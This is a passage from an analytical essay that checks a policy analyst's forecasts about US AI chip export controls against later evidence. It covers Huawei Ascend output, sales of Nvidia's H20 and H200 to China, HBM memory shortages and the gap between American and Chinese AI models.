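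Liang also said that the largest models used roughly 800 billion active parameters for each token, while the most advanced Chinese models used tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute. In 2024, by contrast, he had said that money wasn't the problem. He also blamed part of the gap on a lack of high-quality labeled data, which he said was limited by time, not money or chips, according to a translation by Momentum Works (2026). Liang was talking to investors, which gave him a reason to stress how much hardware DeepSeek still needed to buy.

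The recent deliveries show that DeepSeek did eventually expand. Liang reportedly told the investors that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarizes a Chinese press report from June that large technology companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300s directly. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek from upgrading, though it did so slowly, as Heim had predicted.

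### The gap in model quality

Heim's expectation that the gap between American and Chinese models might widen again has held up less well. In January 2025, participants in the Chinese meeting put China three to nine months behind. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared the two countries' models on an index that combines many benchmark scores. It judged that the Chinese models had not fallen far behind and that the gap had changed little. By that summer, according to Cunningham, Western commentators were calling Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a frontier-class model.

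This is surprising given how much less compute Chinese developers have. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Heim's 2023 figures give a rough estimate of the expected lag. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of four, effective compute grows sixteenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach the same level about ten months after the leader. The participants in the Chinese meeting had estimated a shorter lag of three to nine months.

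One likely reason is that following takes less compute than leading. Participants in the Chinese meeting thought a follower needs only about a tenth as much, because others have already run the experiments that failed. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

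Neither method helps a company overtake the leader, so a small and steady gap doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the gap in models has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has too. But the steady gap also means the controls have not so far produced the widening that Heim thought possible. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the true gap may be growing. Public benchmarks could miss this because, as Heim and Huang pointed out, American companies keep some of their best models private. Chinese developers can't distill a model they can't use, so they could fall further behind if American companies kept more of their best work private.

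## Huawei's output and the H20, in numbers

Chinese companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips can turn to Huawei, so Heim's case also depends on how many AI chips Huawei makes and how good they are. Shortly before the January 2025 conversation, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B. It found that TSMC had probably made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, on its 7-nanometer process.

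Heim told ChinaTalk that this broke both of the US rules on what TSMC may make for Chinese customers. He admitted that shell companies make compliance tricky but thought TSMC should have noticed, because the die measured about 600 square millimeters, far larger than a phone chip, and a manufacturer discusses a design with its customer throughout. He suspected that TSMC's lawyers didn't talk to its engineers. Blablová and Rahman (2025) identify the official customer as Sophgo, a Chinese firm, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it followed the rules.

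Heim also suggested, more tentatively, that Huawei still needed TSMC because SMIC was having production problems. He called this "a good story you can spin" and said it was still unclear whether TSMC had made all the dies. Later evidence supports this reading. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC had struggled to get started and that Huawei relied on more than 2.9 million TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025.

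Huawei's Ascend 950, designed for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that Huawei now depends more on SMIC. One defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. If 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, as Epoch AI assumes in an example, then at the same defect rate about 35 percent of the 950's dies would work, compared with about 18 percent of the 910C's. More of the smaller dies also fit on each silicon wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many working dies per wafer. But the 950 has only about half the processing speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three quarters.

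### 200,000 chips or 800,000

On June 12, Kessler gave Congress the production figure later used in the August episode, 200,000 Ascends for 2025. He also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

In a March 2025 post outside ChinaTalk, Heim had predicted that Huawei would produce up to a million H100-equivalents that year, a measure that weights each chip by its processing speed. Kessler's 200,000 chips would equal only about 150,000 H100s, even if all of them were 910Cs.

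Most of the difference probably comes from the TSMC dies. A 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million would make 1.45 million chips, equal to about 1.1 million H100s before any losses in assembly. That is close to Heim's March figure. SMIC's production was much smaller, but where the die was made doesn't matter to a Chinese company buying an Ascend. Heim didn't mention the stockpile in August, when he compared the H20 only with the lower figure.

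Patel and colleagues estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI estimates 800,000, but it takes some of its data on memory from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. The 805,000 Ascends equal about 550,000 H100s in processing speed. That is roughly half Heim's upper limit in March, but more than three times what he assumed in August.

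### What a million H20s would add

Heim told ChinaTalk that the H20 had about a seventh of the H100's processing speed. The H20's memory bandwidth was 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's 910C. But Heim thought quantity mattered more than quality. By some projections, Nvidia would sell China a million H20s, five times Huawei's supposed output, while the US would produce around 10 million AI chips that year. The 10 million figure is plausible, since McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives about 4.5 million for Nvidia and 3 million for Google, before counting AMD, Amazon and others.

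Counting chips can mislead, however, because a 910C does over five times as many operations per second as an H20. The table compares total capacity, using Blablová and Rahman's specifications for the Huawei chips and Heim's figure of one-seventh for the H20.

| Chips | Total processing speed (million TFLOP/s) | Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 H20s | 141 | 4.0 |
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 150 | 0.64 |
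| 805,000 Ascends (653,000 910Cs, the rest 910Bs) | 548 | 2.3 |

If Huawei made only 200,000 chips, a million H20s would roughly double the processing speed China gained that year and add more than six times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's chips did. If Huawei made 805,000, the H20s would add only about a quarter as much processing speed as Huawei's chips, but still 1.7 times as much bandwidth. Heim's argument therefore holds even if the production figure is off by a factor of four, but only as an argument about deployment, where bandwidth matters most. He accepted that the controls were still limiting training even with the H20 on sale. He thought the chip had become more valuable since Nvidia designed it, because reasoning models generate many more tokens.

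### Half a B200

Trump had also said he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest chip generation, Blackwell, reduced by 30 to 50 percent. Heim gave the range as 15 to 50 percent and said a B200 reduced that much would still be roughly two to three times as good as Huawei's chip.

Heim's estimate is a little too high on paper. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second and the 910C 752 trillion, so a B200 with its performance cut by 15 percent would be 2.5 times as fast as the 910C, and one cut by half would be 1.5 times as fast. But DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, rather than the 76 percent expected from the specifications. If the B200 keeps its full advantage over the H100, the range becomes 1.9 to 3.2, almost exactly what Heim said. The B200's advantage would be larger still for models that use shorter, less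 precise numbers, which Blackwell chips handle directly and the 910C does not.

Heim argued more generally that AI chips improve so fast that cutting their performance by 15 to 50 percent hardly matters. A B200 with half its performance would still be faster than an H100, which the US had banned from export to China since 2022. He thought a chip for export should be more like seven times worse.

### The case for selling

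Supporters of chip sales argue that China will develop its own chips more slowly if its companies can buy Nvidia's. If Alibaba buys an H20, Huawei loses a sale and a customer who might have found faults in its software. Heim called this a fair argument but doubted that the sales would slow China much. China regards its semiconductor industry as an existential priority, he said, and phones pay for much of the progress. Chipmakers usually introduce a new process with phone chips and use it for AI chips later, so SMIC would improve even if nobody bought an Ascend.

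Heim also argued against the hope that Chinese developers will stay dependent on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. He described switching as a one-time effort that American companies had already made, as Google did when it moved to its own chips. He also compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which sold cars in China for decades without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD. But he probably made switching sound too easy. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, and they still couldn't complete a training run.

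Responding to the claim that chip sales make an invasion of Taiwan less likely, Heim pointed out that most Chinese companies could still have TSMC make anything except AI chips. Miller added that the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are mostly for phones and PCs. Banning the H20 would therefore leave most of China's dependence on Taiwan in place. Schneider thought a large American lead in AI might even deter an invasion.

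Miller also pointed out that Nvidia's interests differ from those of its American customers. Selling chips to China is good for Nvidia but creates stronger competition for US AI companies. Few of them had complained, and Heim said this was partly because they depended on Nvidia and didn't want to anger Huang. Anthropic, which was becoming less dependent on Nvidia, had spoken out.

### Memory and machines before chips

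Heim said he would complain more about selling China Blackwell chips than H20s, and that news of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines going there would probably give him a heart attack. He said that if he were running China, he would ask for high-bandwidth memory before H20s, because memory would let Huawei build better chips.

The numbers support him on memory. Each H20 has six stacks of memory, so a million H20s have six million. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight each. With six million stacks of suitable memory, Huawei could make about 740,000 910Cs, which would have about four times the total processing speed of a million H20s. This assumes that Huawei has enough dies, but Patel and colleagues expected that by the end of 2025 SMIC could supply them and memory would be the bottleneck.

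China had stockpiled memory before the ban on it took effect. Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks in the month between the ban's announcement and the compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. Huawei could then make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 using only Chinese memory, compared with over five million if it had as much memory as it wanted.

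Huawei seems to have done much better than the lower forecast. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends:

- 750,000 use slower memory that isn't HBM. Huawei designed this version of the 950 for reading a user's prompt, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer.
- 430,000 are 910Cs that use what remains of the stockpile.
- 240,000 use HBM from Chinese manufacturers.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

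Patel and colleagues were thus about right on how far Chinese HBM would go, but they had dismissed the slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Even the 240,000 may be too high. In late November, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named a source for the HBM it was shipping. CNews reports in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) that rising memory costs have also led Chinese chipmakers to raise prices for new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months. These increases are a clearer sign of shortage than any evidence available in January 2025, when Miller asked about cheap chip rentals.

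### How massive is the gap?

In August 2025 Heim said he was "a firm believer" that the gap between Chinese and American chip supply would be massive. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 support this. Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide as much compute as about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million provide as much as 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than about 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

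McGuire had reached a similar result in December 2025. He assumed that Huawei would make either 400,000 or 800,000 chips that year and calculated that even 800,000 would give it only 5 percent of Nvidia's compute, falling to 2 percent in 2027. He described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already published an estimate of 805,000. McGuire attributed to their firm a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000, which resembles their forecast for 2026. The mistake strengthens his conclusion, because the 800,000 he treated as an extreme case was probably close to the true number.

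These figures compare one year's production by two companies, not the total computing power of the two countries. China also has the Nvidia chips it bought earlier and those it smuggles or rents, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the US controlled more than 70 percent of the world's AI processing power, which doesn't imply that China has only a twenty-fifth as much computing power as the US.

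Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If China expands its memory production very quickly, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### The H200 and Beijing's answer

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire writes that concern about Huawei as a competitor was part of the reason. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a report that White House officials had been impressed by Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, and had found that it performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell chips.

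On paper, the CloudMatrix has about 1.8 times the processing speed of the Nvidia system if that system uses B200s, but it needs more than five times as many chips. Even the 805,000 Ascends of 2025 would fill only about 2,100 CloudMatrix systems. Heim had warned in August that people paid too much attention to the quality of Huawei's products and too little to the quantity.

McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028. Actual shipments were far smaller. In July 2026, Kessler reported only a few, and Beijing was still preparing to allow limited purchases. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts saw these purchases as temporary relief for companies short of training chips. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case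 import licenses* (James, 2026), each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US license but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, under 3 percent of the number McGuire had worried about.

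The ChinaTalk group had not expected Beijing to keep restricting imports after Washington approved a much better chip. When Chinese agencies warned companies about the H20 in August 2025, Schneider suggested that Beijing might be feigning reluctance to make the sale easier to defend in Washington, and said that demand would persist. McGuire later called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Heim came closer when he predicted that Nvidia would lose market share in China, as Intel already had, even if the US allowed sales. He also said that if he were in charge in China, he would make companies buy every chip Huawei could produce and fill the remaining need with Nvidia's.

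### Did the controls help Huawei?

Critics say the export controls pushed China to build the industry the US wanted to hold back, and some evidence supports them. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI says that when the controls force Chinese developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the developers' complaints help Huawei improve its software. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are set to dominate China's market for AI servers. Heim himself said that US policy had signaled to Huawei that it should make its own chips and that there was "no going back".

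China wanted its own chips well before the export controls. Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 government plan identified hardware as a weakness in Chinese AI. A large share of the Chinese market doesn't mean that Huawei makes enough chips, since its share can rise simply because Nvidia isn't selling there.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests Heim was right that it would protect Huawei whether or not the US allowed sales. Critics can reply that Beijing became cautious because Washington had already cut off supplies. When Schneider said in August 2025 that Chinese buyers knew the door could close at any time, Heim replied, "We closed it." Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. The controls probably made Chinese companies adopt domestic chips sooner, but left them with much less compute in the meantime.

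Whether that is a good trade for the US depends on when AI matters most. Heim conceded that if AI isn't decisive in the next four or five years, selling H20s does little harm, because much better chips will have replaced them by then. He was unsure about the timing but thought AI could be "a really big deal" within three or four years, and he wanted to limit the risk. His concession also strengthens the critics' argument, because if the decisive period comes in the 2030s, a Huawei that the controls helped to strengthen will still matter long after the H20s are obsolete.
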